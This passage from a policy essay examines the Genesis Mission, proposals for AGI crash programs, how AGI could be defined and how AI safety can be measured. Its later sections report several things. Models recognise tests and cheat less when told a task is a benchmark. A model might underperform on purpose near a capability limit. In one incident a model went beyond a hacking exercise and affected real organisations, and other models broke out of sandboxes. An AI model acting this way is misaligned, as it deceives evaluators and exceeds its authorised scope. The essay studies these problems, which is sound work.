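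Trump's order does not mention doubling anything. The Department of Energy added that goal the same day, in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* sets the two wordings side by side. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists doubling among the goals that Genesis acquired over its first year, although the department had announced it on the first day.

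Officials have since described the goal in different ways. In March 2026 Darío Gil, the under secretary of energy who directs Genesis, spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of research spending, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In July the White House spoke of doubling "America's R&D output." Output and productivity are different quantities, since doubling both spending and results would double output but leave productivity unchanged.

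Productivity can also rise while scientific output falls. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* proposed cutting the budget of its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of physical science, by $1.1 billion, or about 13%. If that cut reduced results by only 5%, productivity would rise by 9%.

The deadline has been loose too. "Within a decade" of the launch means by late 2035. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that about two weeks after the launch, a congressman asked Gil for a time frame and Gil did not specify one. In June 2026, Gil said R&D productivity would double within the next 10 years (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026), which, taken literally, moves the date to 2036.

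Even a perfect measure of scientific productivity would not show how much Genesis had contributed, because scientists already use AI systems that companies built for other purposes, and those systems are improving quickly. American science could double its productivity without Genesis, or fall short of doubling even if Genesis helped.

### Deadlines that the department could meet

Trump's order does contain firm dates, but they concern the platform and the paperwork:

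| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | list at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | February 22 | identify available computing resources |
| 120 | March 24 | choose the first data and models, and plan for more |
| 240 | July 22 | review robotic laboratories |
| 270 | August 21 | "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge |
| 365 | November 24 | first yearly report to the president |

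The Department of Energy published a list of 26 scientific challenges for the Genesis Mission on February 12 (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). In July, about a month before the 270-day deadline, it presented a recorded demonstration of the platform. Meeting such dates is good evidence that the department is well organized but much weaker evidence that science will go faster, as with the Polaris planning charts.

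A recording can show that a system's parts worked together at least once. But the presenters choose the problem, much as the Georgetown researchers chose their Russian sentences in 1954, and they can repeat the run until it goes well. The department could learn more by letting outside scientists bring problems that the platform's builders have not seen.

*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the department's achievements at the mission's first anniversary, including 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools from partners, and a new supercomputer named Lux. Nearly all of these are things the program has started or obtained, which is to be expected after one year. But the same kind of list would look just as impressive after nine years.

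### What the director proposed to count

Gil gave Congress several measures of success at the December 2025 hearing, and they vary a good deal in quality.

Computing capacity, in calculations per second, is the easiest to count. The government can raise it by buying machines, even if they sit idle. The Fifth Generation project's target for logical inferences per second had the same weakness.

Gil also named the size of scientific datasets and their readiness for use in AI. Data may matter more than computing, and Gil called it "the heart of the equation." Size is easier to measure than readiness, which somebody has to judge, so a large collection of badly labeled measurements could count for more than a small, careful one.

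Adoption, meaning whether scientists use the models, at least depends on choices made by people outside the program. But the department gives its grant winners access to the platform, so every new award adds potential users even if the platform is no better than what they already had. The Human Brain Project's evaluators had a similar problem with people who logged in only once.

The most promising measure is the models' ability to solve problems. It could become a valid intermediate test if outsiders set the problems and kept them hidden, as in DARPA's speech competitions, but it is closer to a demonstration if the builders choose the problems themselves.

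None of these measures shows how much useful science the country gets for its money. Gil told the hearing that AI models can be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, but speeding up one step may do little for the whole project. If a calculation takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes it 1,000 times faster, the project runs only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before. A project cannot double its speed unless AI speeds up steps that used to take at least half its time. But faster calculations also let scientists try many more ideas, which may improve the results even when the project takes just as long.

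Some of the smaller goals are much easier to test than the doubling. Gil told Axios that he wanted quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The nuclear energy challenge, one of the 26, aims to build reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. A judge could check most of these goals, and the 2028 date is close enough that someone could be held responsible for missing it. Reactors take years to build, though, so the nuclear program will need some earlier sign that its AI tools are working.

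### Hundreds of projects

The sums that officials have announced for Genesis are of very different kinds:

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $320 million | awards in December 2025, mostly for the platform |
| $293 million | a competition for research projects, opened in March 2026 |
| over $5 billion | commitments by more than 15 federal agencies, announced in July 2026 |
| $2.5 billion | computing, AI tools and other help from partners |
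| $1.2 billion | request for a new office of AI and quantum computing in 2027 |
| up to $468 million | a Senate committee's draft for Genesis-related work in 2027 |

These sums may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice. The $5 billion includes research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and the use of facilities, and the White House did not say how much of it was new money.

Much of the work is not new either. Zhang noted that the department began taking applications for some of the December 2025 awards in 2024, before Genesis existed. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the department drew the 26 challenges largely from existing projects at its laboratories and took most of the money from its regular budget. This looks like relabeling, and outsiders cannot tell how much research Genesis has added.

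The March 2026 competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 winners. Universities lead 168 of the projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. The largest project, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years. If the department spends the full $293 million, the average award will be about $1 million.

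The department described the winners as coming from a "response spanning all 50 states." That phrase probably refers to the applicants, so it does not show that every state received money. The department used merit review, and a competition this popular would attract good proposals from most of the country anyway. But IFP expected politics to make it hard for the department to choose fewer priorities, because some laboratories would lose and members of Congress might withdraw their support if their states got nothing.

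With so many applicants, the department could have tested the platform directly by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers rated about equally, giving the winners access and comparing the two groups' work several years later. Judging research is difficult, but independent scientists could rate the results without knowing who had used the platform. Similar randomized trials settled which cancer screening saved lives, and the department could still run one with later rounds of awards.

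The government expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33, although IFP had advised narrowing it. The list now includes finding the causes of chronic disease, speeding up the design of weapons components, searching decades of space data and curing childhood cancers.

A long list has some merit, because AI is useful in many fields and nobody knows where it will help most. However, the rival approaches in Nelson's fighter example all aimed at one aircraft, so managers could compare them and drop the weak ones. It is hard to compare a better electricity grid with a better understanding of galaxies, so managers will probably find it harder to drop weak projects from the Genesis portfolio.

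### The dispute over research money

Scientists began to worry about who would pay for Genesis almost as soon as it started. In late 2025 the department created an office for AI and quantum computing and another for fusion, both outside the Office of Science. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science would shrink and be left with whatever the new offices did not want. Particle and nuclear physicists later said they expected the department to squeeze their programs to help pay for Genesis.

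The administration's 2027 budget request gave them reason to worry. It proposed the 13% cut to the Office of Science while calling Genesis one of the office's main priorities. The American Institute of Physics reported much smaller proposed cuts to computing (1%) and fusion (6%). The request would have cut environmental modeling by 76% and directed part of the remaining money toward AI and Genesis. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that other science agencies involved in Genesis also faced cuts.

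In November 2026 Gil rejected reports that the department was diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as diverting. If a physics group keeps its grant but has to add an AI project to it, the department can say it has not moved any money, while the physicists can say they have less for physics. Proposed cuts also may not happen, because Congress decides. The department could do much to settle the matter by publishing what it spent on each research program before Genesis and what it now spends on work in that program that does not count toward Genesis.

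### Congress asks for details

Genesis depends on Congress for new money because an executive order cannot supply it, as *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains. The House Appropriations Committee expressed support and asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The committee announced that its bill would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion, a small increase, with more for AI. The bill would not fund the new AI and quantum office, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*.

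The Senate also rejected the request for $1.2 billion. In November a Senate committee proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. The two chambers had not agreed on a final figure by early December, and the government was running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

Gil told Wilkinson that the program was "limited by funding" and needed Congress to adopt it as its own. IFP would instead have the department name concrete outcomes before Congress funds them. That order seems better, since lawmakers lose most of their leverage once laboratories in their states depend on the money. The administration's priorities were also hard to follow. APS News (2026) pointed out that the administration's request left out the American Science Cloud, the shared computing system that the department calls the "cornerstone" of the platform's infrastructure.

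### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," protects Americans' interests and improves their lives. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report. Trump did not announce a measure of success, a deadline or a budget.

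A coordinating group may not need an endpoint of its own, but its name is more of a problem. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, while Trump has been using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The Department of Energy has adopted his usage. In July it described its awards as AI research, but in October it announced more of them under the title *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). By November it was calling Lux its first "SI" supercomputer.

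Counting every AI tool as super intelligence redefines success, because the government can then truthfully say that it leads in super intelligence, or has deployed it, without anyone having built what researchers mean by the term.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a more conventional crash program, like the Manhattan Project, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal included multiyear contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. Congress has not created such a program, and Genesis aims instead to apply AI to science.

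The commission's definition of AGI contained two different thresholds. It described systems as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, then added that these would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could match a typical adult at everything and still fall far short of the second threshold, so a contractor in a program using this definition could claim success while a critic disputed it.

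Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the idea, told Axios in early 2025 that the United States had to move first and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way but he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

Being first is a difficult endpoint because it depends on a rival's progress, which is often secret. Kuiken advised against relying on intelligence agencies to report that China had pulled ahead, and wanted the government to assume that a surprise could come at any time. That may be prudent, but a government that assumes this could never conclude from evidence about China that the race was over. During the Second World War, the Americans learned only late in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and by then their own project had long since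 stopped depending on whether Germany was close.

### China's targets for use

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan. It calls for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure adoption, so nobody has to decide whether a machine is intelligent to tell if they have been met.

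The adoption targets leave open what counts as use. The percentage could mean the share of people who own a smart device, the share of companies that have bought an AI product, or the share of work that people do with one. A factory that installs a chatbot nobody consults would raise the share of companies but not the share of work. Local officials who filed weak patents to meet their December targets would have little trouble meeting a loosely defined adoption target.

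China has already had trouble with a related measure, computing capacity. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that developers had announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Local governments had encouraged rapid construction. Many of the centers were suited to training models and located in remote places with cheap electricity, but customers increasingly wanted to run finished models close to their users.

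The 80% figure came from press reports, not an audit, and demand for AI has grown so much since that many of the centers may have found customers. Even so, for a while a count of installed machines would have shown great progress when much of the equipment was idle. Gil's first measure would have the same flaw unless the department also reported how much of its computing capacity scientists use.

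### Can AGI be an endpoint?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no single level of ability will suddenly transform the economy or the balance of power. AI affects the world as people find uses for it, change how they work and learn to trust it, which can take decades. If AGI were defined by its economic effects, people could recognize it only long after it was built. A definition based on abilities could be tested earlier but would not help a government predict what was about to happen or decide what to do about it.

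Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, raises a different difficulty in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). She expects AI to remain extremely uneven, far better than people at some tasks and oddly poor at others. If so, there may never be a single moment when AI matches people in general. It would pass them at one task after another, and researchers could argue for years about when it had passed them at enough tasks to count as their equal. Some already think current systems have reached that point.

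*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors, proposes defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores AI on ten of the broad abilities into which psychologists have long divided human thinking, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and the tests are adapted from ones designed for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%.

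This improves on "human-level at most tasks" because two laboratories could apply it and get roughly the same answer. It also shows where a system is weak, which a yes-or-no verdict on AGI would not. The group warns that a strength can hide a weakness. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may seem to remember a project because its developers give it all the notes each time.

The total score is less informative. A system that scores 90% on every ability and one that scores 100% on nine and zero on the tenth both get 90%, although their abilities are very different. The equal weights are also a choice, and a government interested in weapons or medical research would probably weight the abilities differently. So the definition provides a test, but not agreement that a system that passes it is worth having. A country could meet the definition exactly and still be disappointed,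 as the Soviet Union was with a space shuttle that met all its specifications.

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that at least one ability might have sudden effects. AI that could do all the work of AI researchers might speed up its own improvement, and the change could come much faster than earlier technologies spread. But this is an argument for watching that ability in particular, which doesn't require deciding whether the system is AGI.

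In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas ask how anyone could tell that AGI was a Manhattan Project away. They argue that a crash program makes sense once scientists understand the problem well enough to list the remaining steps, because money and people can then greatly shorten the time. They propose research on how close the field is to that point. They also warn that governments that believed the field had reached it might quickly become more secretive and less willing to cooperate.

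By the end of 1942 the Manhattan Project had such a list, with some uncertain entries. AI companies have part of one, since adding computing power and data has improved their models fairly predictably for years. But it is hard to know whether a roadmap leads to AGI without defining AGI, so the roadmap test cannot replace a definition. The test works better for narrower goals, such as a model that can design and run a certain kind of experiment without help.

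### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft, with a great deal of money at stake, have already tried to use AGI as an endpoint. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI gave it rights to the company's technology, but not to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The board was not a neutral judge, because its decision could limit Microsoft's rights.

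The Information reported in December 2024 that a later agreement between the companies, from 2023, treated AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check profits, but a company could earn that much from advertising and subscriptions with systems few would call AGI. It could also build AGI and lose money on it.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. This dealt with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have needed a test for AGI. In 2026 the companies revised the contract again and dropped the condition, so OpenAI's payments now continue until a fixed date, regardless of what its technology can do.

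This solution made sense for them because they needed to settle who would pay whom and for how long. A government that wants AGI itself can also end a program on a fixed date, but that would not show whether the program had succeeded.

### Measuring a limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed using a measure of capability to restrain AI. Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

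Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If p1 to pn are the probabilities that it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

If a model gives the four pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

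Measuring how well a model predicts text takes little compute, and the measure changes smoothly. Anyone with access to the model can calculate it on newly written text that the model has not seen. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge, and models that do it better have generally been more capable.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at work such as writing software without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would give laboratories good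 reason to shift effort toward reinforcement learning, just as the engineer in the two-task model shifts toward whatever the bonus rewards.

A limit on model capability also reverses the usual incentive to game tests. Programs that report progress benefit from high scores, so a sponsor can discount an impressive result. A laboratory close to a limit benefits if its model looks weaker than it is, and a model that recognizes the test might perform badly on purpose. Hidden tasks worked well in speech recognition competitions, where teams were trying to win, but they would not be enough here. The judge would have to work out the best that a model could do, which takes much more skill and access than recording a score.

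## What a national AI effort would probably repeat

The Genesis Mission is a year old and the proposed AGI program does not exist, so nobody knows how a national AI effort will turn out. The forecast below draws on earlier programs and covers an American program that spends at least $1 billion a year for five years, whether it grows out of Genesis or aims at AGI. Each pattern has a sign that an outsider could check. The percentages are judgments, and the counts depend on which programs one includes.

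| Pattern | Earlier cases | What would count as a repeat | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs reported as progress | 4 | yearly reports lead with money, machines, projects or users | high (90%) |
| Staged demonstrations | 4 | a major demonstration on a problem the builders chose, with no outside repetition within a year | fairly high (75%) |
| Spreading and relabeling | 4 | a review finds that a third of the research began before the program | fairly high (75%) |
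| Widening aims | 3 | officials add more priorities than they drop | medium (65%) |
| Difficulty in stopping | 4 | no major line of work ends because of its results | medium (60%) |
| Neglected safety work | 5 | an outside review finds that managers cut or delayed safety work to save time or money | fairly high (80%) |

### Reports, demonstrations and money

The cancer virus program counted staff and publications, the Fifth Generation's defenders counted trained engineers, the Human Brain Project counted users, and Golden Dome's managers have pointed to committed funds. Genesis already reports its progress in much the same way. Officials can count such things in time for the first report, whereas good science may take years, so they can fall into this habit without meaning to mislead anyone. Congress could weaken the habit by requiring the program to report one result each year that outsiders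 score, such as how well the platform does on problems its builders have not seen.

Earlier programs arranged or described four demonstrations too favorably: the 1954 translations, the Homing Overlay tests, the robotic vehicle on its familiar road and the 1997 sensor flight. Genesis has shown a recorded run of its platform. AI companies choose their examples too, but outsiders can check some of them unusually well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it makes no difference who picked the theorem. Customers can also try a commercial model on their own problems as soon as it is released. A government platform open only to grant winners gets much less outside scrutiny.

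Relabeling is easier to see in AI today than spreading. Genesis appears to have relabeled existing laboratory projects, as the nuclear aircraft's contractors and the defense laboratories did. The evidence for spreading comes from the Clinch River reactor and the Pentagon's program for dual-use technology. Reviewers chose the Genesis projects on merit, and merit review has largely protected the National Institutes of Health from this kind of politics. Spreading would become more likely if Genesis began to build data centers, because those bring construction jobs that members of Congress can claim credit for.

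Crash programs have both widened and narrowed their aims. The cancer virus program, the Human Brain Project and the synthetic fuels program all widened them, and Genesis went from 26 challenges to 33 within a year. But the Strategic Defense Initiative narrowed its aims in 1991, the Human Brain Project narrowed its aims after 2015, and Golden Dome's first stage is much smaller than the shield Trump promised. Aims seem to widen while money is growing and to narrow when a deadline or a hostile review approaches. Both could happen within five years, so confidence is only medium. A rule that officials must drop one priority for each one they add would help.

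A national AI effort would probably be hard to stop. Managers struggled to end the nuclear aircraft, the Clinch River reactor and the directed-energy weapons, and the Manhattan Project continued after Germany was no longer a threat. The best counterexamples come from AI. The government dropped most machine translation research after one critical report, and ended its speech program in 1976 although a system had met the targets. Those programs were small and had few defenders, whereas a national effort today would have large companies, data centers and a named rival to keep it going. It is too early to see this pattern in Genesis, and a director with ARPA-E's freedom to move money from weak projects to strong ones could probably avoid it.

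### Money and staff for safety

Safety work suffered at some point in five of the seven programs compared earlier, including Windscale and Apollo, which had clear goals. That count probably overstates the risk, since historians study programs that had accidents. But there is also direct evidence from AI.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. It put two of its leading researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in charge of a team to work on the problem. Both left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report in Fortune that OpenAI never provided the promised computing power.

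OpenAI promised a specific amount, a fifth of its 2023 supply of computing power, but no outsider could check how the company divided that supply, and nobody could penalize it for falling short. The promised amount would also have become a smaller share as the supply grew, falling to only 2% of the total after tenfold growth.

The American government's AI safety body has changed too. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that scored DARPA's speech competitions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests companies' systems, under voluntary agreements, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but Lutnick also asked it to assess rival countries' AI and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American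 technology. That September it published an evaluation that found the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were behind American ones.

The center now has to help the industry it examines. The Atomic Energy Commission had a much stronger form of this conflict because it also issued the industry's licenses. The center's new name is less worrying, since it does not necessarily mean less safety work, and testing for weapons risks is safety work.

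Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading systems before and after their release and funds research through its Alignment Project. The OpenAI case and the renamed institutes don't show how much the whole field spends on safety, which may well have grown along with the companies.

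### Measured capability, unmeasured safety

Missile defense officials planned 19 intercept attempts between 1999 and 2005. By comparison, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, a single model's scores on 212 benchmarks for an assessment published in September 2026 (METR, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such benchmark, which covers 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, compared with 81.3% for another recent Anthropic model. Customers provide a further test because they stop paying for a model that does not help them.

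Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more skeptical in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting," and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Both views can be right, because benchmarks can show that one model writes better software than another, but even together they do not measure which country is ahead.

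Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite finishing line, and that the only plausible one for AGI is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. A government could prove it had this advantage only by using it, so winning the race would be about as hard to test as a missile shield. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 unanswered research questions, including how to measure the American lead. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

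Part of AI safety can be measured, such as how long testers need to find a "universal jailbreak," a general way around the safeguards that are supposed to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Nobody has a comparable number for how likely a model is to act against its operators' wishes when the stakes are high.

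In the two-task model, this imbalance can make things worse. Suppose again that output and safety compete for an engineer's effort, and that a unit of output is worth 2 and a unit of safety 3. A careful sponsor would set the bonus for output at zero, and the engineer would do 0.67 of each task, for a net value of 2.67. But an AI company's bonus comes mostly from customers and investors, who can see what a model can do but can hardly see how safe it is. If their money acts like a bonus of 1, output triples to 2, safety work stops and the net value falls to 2. Better benchmarks probably strengthen this effect, because people pay more readily for what they can verify.

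A government that offered the same companies more money for capability would add to a bonus that is already too large. Paying for safety would do more good. In the example, a reward of 0.5 for each unit of safety brings safety effort back to 0.67 and still leaves output at 1.67. But the government would need a way to measure safety. If it paid by the hours it takes to find a jailbreak, companies would move effort toward preventing jailbreaks and away from dangers that can't be measured this way.

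The best argument on the other side is that safety research needs powerful models to study, so progress on capability helps it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the stronger arguments for racing, though they oppose racing. Where the argument holds, capability work and safety work help each other, as they do when engineers fire a rocket on a test stand, so rewarding capability also increases safety work. It probably holds for much of the research on how models behave. It does not hold for checks that delay a release, because a company that tests a model for another month can't sell it during that month. On balance, measuring capability so extensively seems likely to make the neglect of safety worse in AI than it was in missile defense, while making exaggerated claims about capability easier to catch.

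### The companies own the systems

The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and bombs. Today private companies own the leading AI systems, and in a national AI effort the government would depend on those companies for models, staff and much of the evidence about the effort's progress.

Several companies are pursuing rival approaches to AI, and their customers can compare the results, so the country has something like Nelson's competing prototypes without paying for all of them. A single national project would lose this advantage. It would also replace customers, who can refuse to pay, with a government that has often found it hard to deny funding.

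The disadvantage is that the companies decide what outsiders see. METR did its November assessment of Mythos 5.2 without payment, which protects it from one kind of pressure. But METR (2026) based its findings on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR concluded that the model was a substantial step beyond its predecessor, but limited this conclusion to "verifiable tasks." METR later used much more internal information to write a fuller assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so a company can give outsiders more access when it wants to. A government paying for the work could make that access a condition of the contract.

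### When the system recognizes the test

Unlike a missile, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic released its latest model on November 9, 2026 in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser ones and goes to vetted organizations. In Anthropic's tests, the model broke out of restricted environments less often than some earlier models had, and the company rated the risk of catastrophic behavior as low. But the model also recognized tests more often than Anthropic's other recent models, which made the good results harder to interpret.

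Anthropic measured this partly by examining the model's internal activity during a large set of automated tests. A judge scored each test from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the tests reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post, cheema credits Anthropic with measuring the problem but complains that the company did not report whether recognizing a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

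That omission matters because test recognition alone can make a model look safer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it treats as real and in 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 20% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 8.2% of the time. If it recognizes 80%, they will see it misbehave 2.8% of the time, although its behavior outside tests has not changed.

There is some early evidence that AI models can behave better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative,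 and it covers one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than its predecessor without the extra line.

Testers could make their tests more realistic, but that can be dangerous. AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and by October it had resumed most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A sealed test is safer, but a model can probably recognize it as a test more easily. A national program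 would therefore need evidence of how models behave in ordinary use as well as in tests.

Anthropic responded to these incidents better than the Shuttle managers responded to damaged O-rings. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' behavior from "very low" to "low," and its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version explains that the incidents had made the company less certain. But it is not clear what would change the estimate again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says that such grades are ultimately "a function of vibes." In one test of how much Mythos 5.2 helped people with difficult biological research, graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed that this did not cross Anthropic's threshold for dangerous biological ability, but wanted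 to know what number would have. He disagreed with the company's judgment on a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

### Proposed safeguards

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features for such a project but takes no position on whether the American government should run one. Most of the seven can be compared with something in the earlier programs.

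| Feature | What it would involve | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | regular reports, an emergency channel, protected dissent | the unsent letters about the X-ray laser |
| Pause protocols | risk thresholds that halt work, and a safety case before each new stage | repeated O-ring damage on the Shuttle |
| Board oversight | technical experts with legal power to refuse | the FDA during Warp Speed |
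| Audit and risk monitoring | a team that estimates risk, separate from those managing it | the Marshall safety director, who reported to the hardware chief |
| Geopolitics division | tracking rivals and planning for crises | the late discovery that Germany had no bomb |
| Verification project | ways to check compliance with a future treaty | none |
| Automated research plan | limits on what AI systems may do in research | none |

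The board is probably the most valuable of these, because the safety judges that failed in earlier programs could usually only advise. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board its authority by law, so the project's managers could not ignore it. Congress would also have to protect the board's budget and staff, because a defense secretary halved the Pentagon's test office with a memorandum even though that office also has a legal basis.

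The emergency channel would follow CRITIC, an American intelligence system set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. At Livermore, though, Roy Woodruff wrote his corrections within days and his director preferred that he not send them, so speed was not the trouble. The proposed dissent channel would help more, because it would have to resolve complaints rather than just record them, and a representative could speak for a researcher who wished to remain anonymous.

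The thresholds that pause protocols depend on are the weakest part of the plan. Hastings-Woodhouse found that the companies' own thresholds were often poorly defined and wanted the project to make better ones an early priority. Until then, staff would report at regular intervals and whenever "effective compute," which combines computing power with improvements in efficiency, had grown by a set factor. In the companies' 2025 policies, that factor was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, those rules would trigger six, three and two reviews, respectively. The efficiency gains also have to be estimated, and a team in a hurry has a reason to underestimate them.

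None of the seven features gives the project an endpoint. The Institute for Progress advised Genesis to choose fewer goals and attach measures to them, which would provide one. But measuring only capability would strengthen the incentive that is already too strong. Each goal should also have a safety condition that the program publishes before it has results, as the FDA did for vaccines. METR and AISI could help judge whether a system meets that condition, though neither can currently stop a company from releasing a model.

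### Whether to try at all

Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks that no set of safeguards would make an AGI project worth attempting. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he calls the race for AGI "a suicide race." He argues that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself quickly, and nobody knows how to control the result. He would rather the government build powerful tools for science, health care and defense. Barnett and Scher also reject a national project. They think it carries high risks of war, lasting authoritarian rule and loss of control of AI, although they concede that it would make safeguards easier to impose and help keep dangerous systems from spreading.

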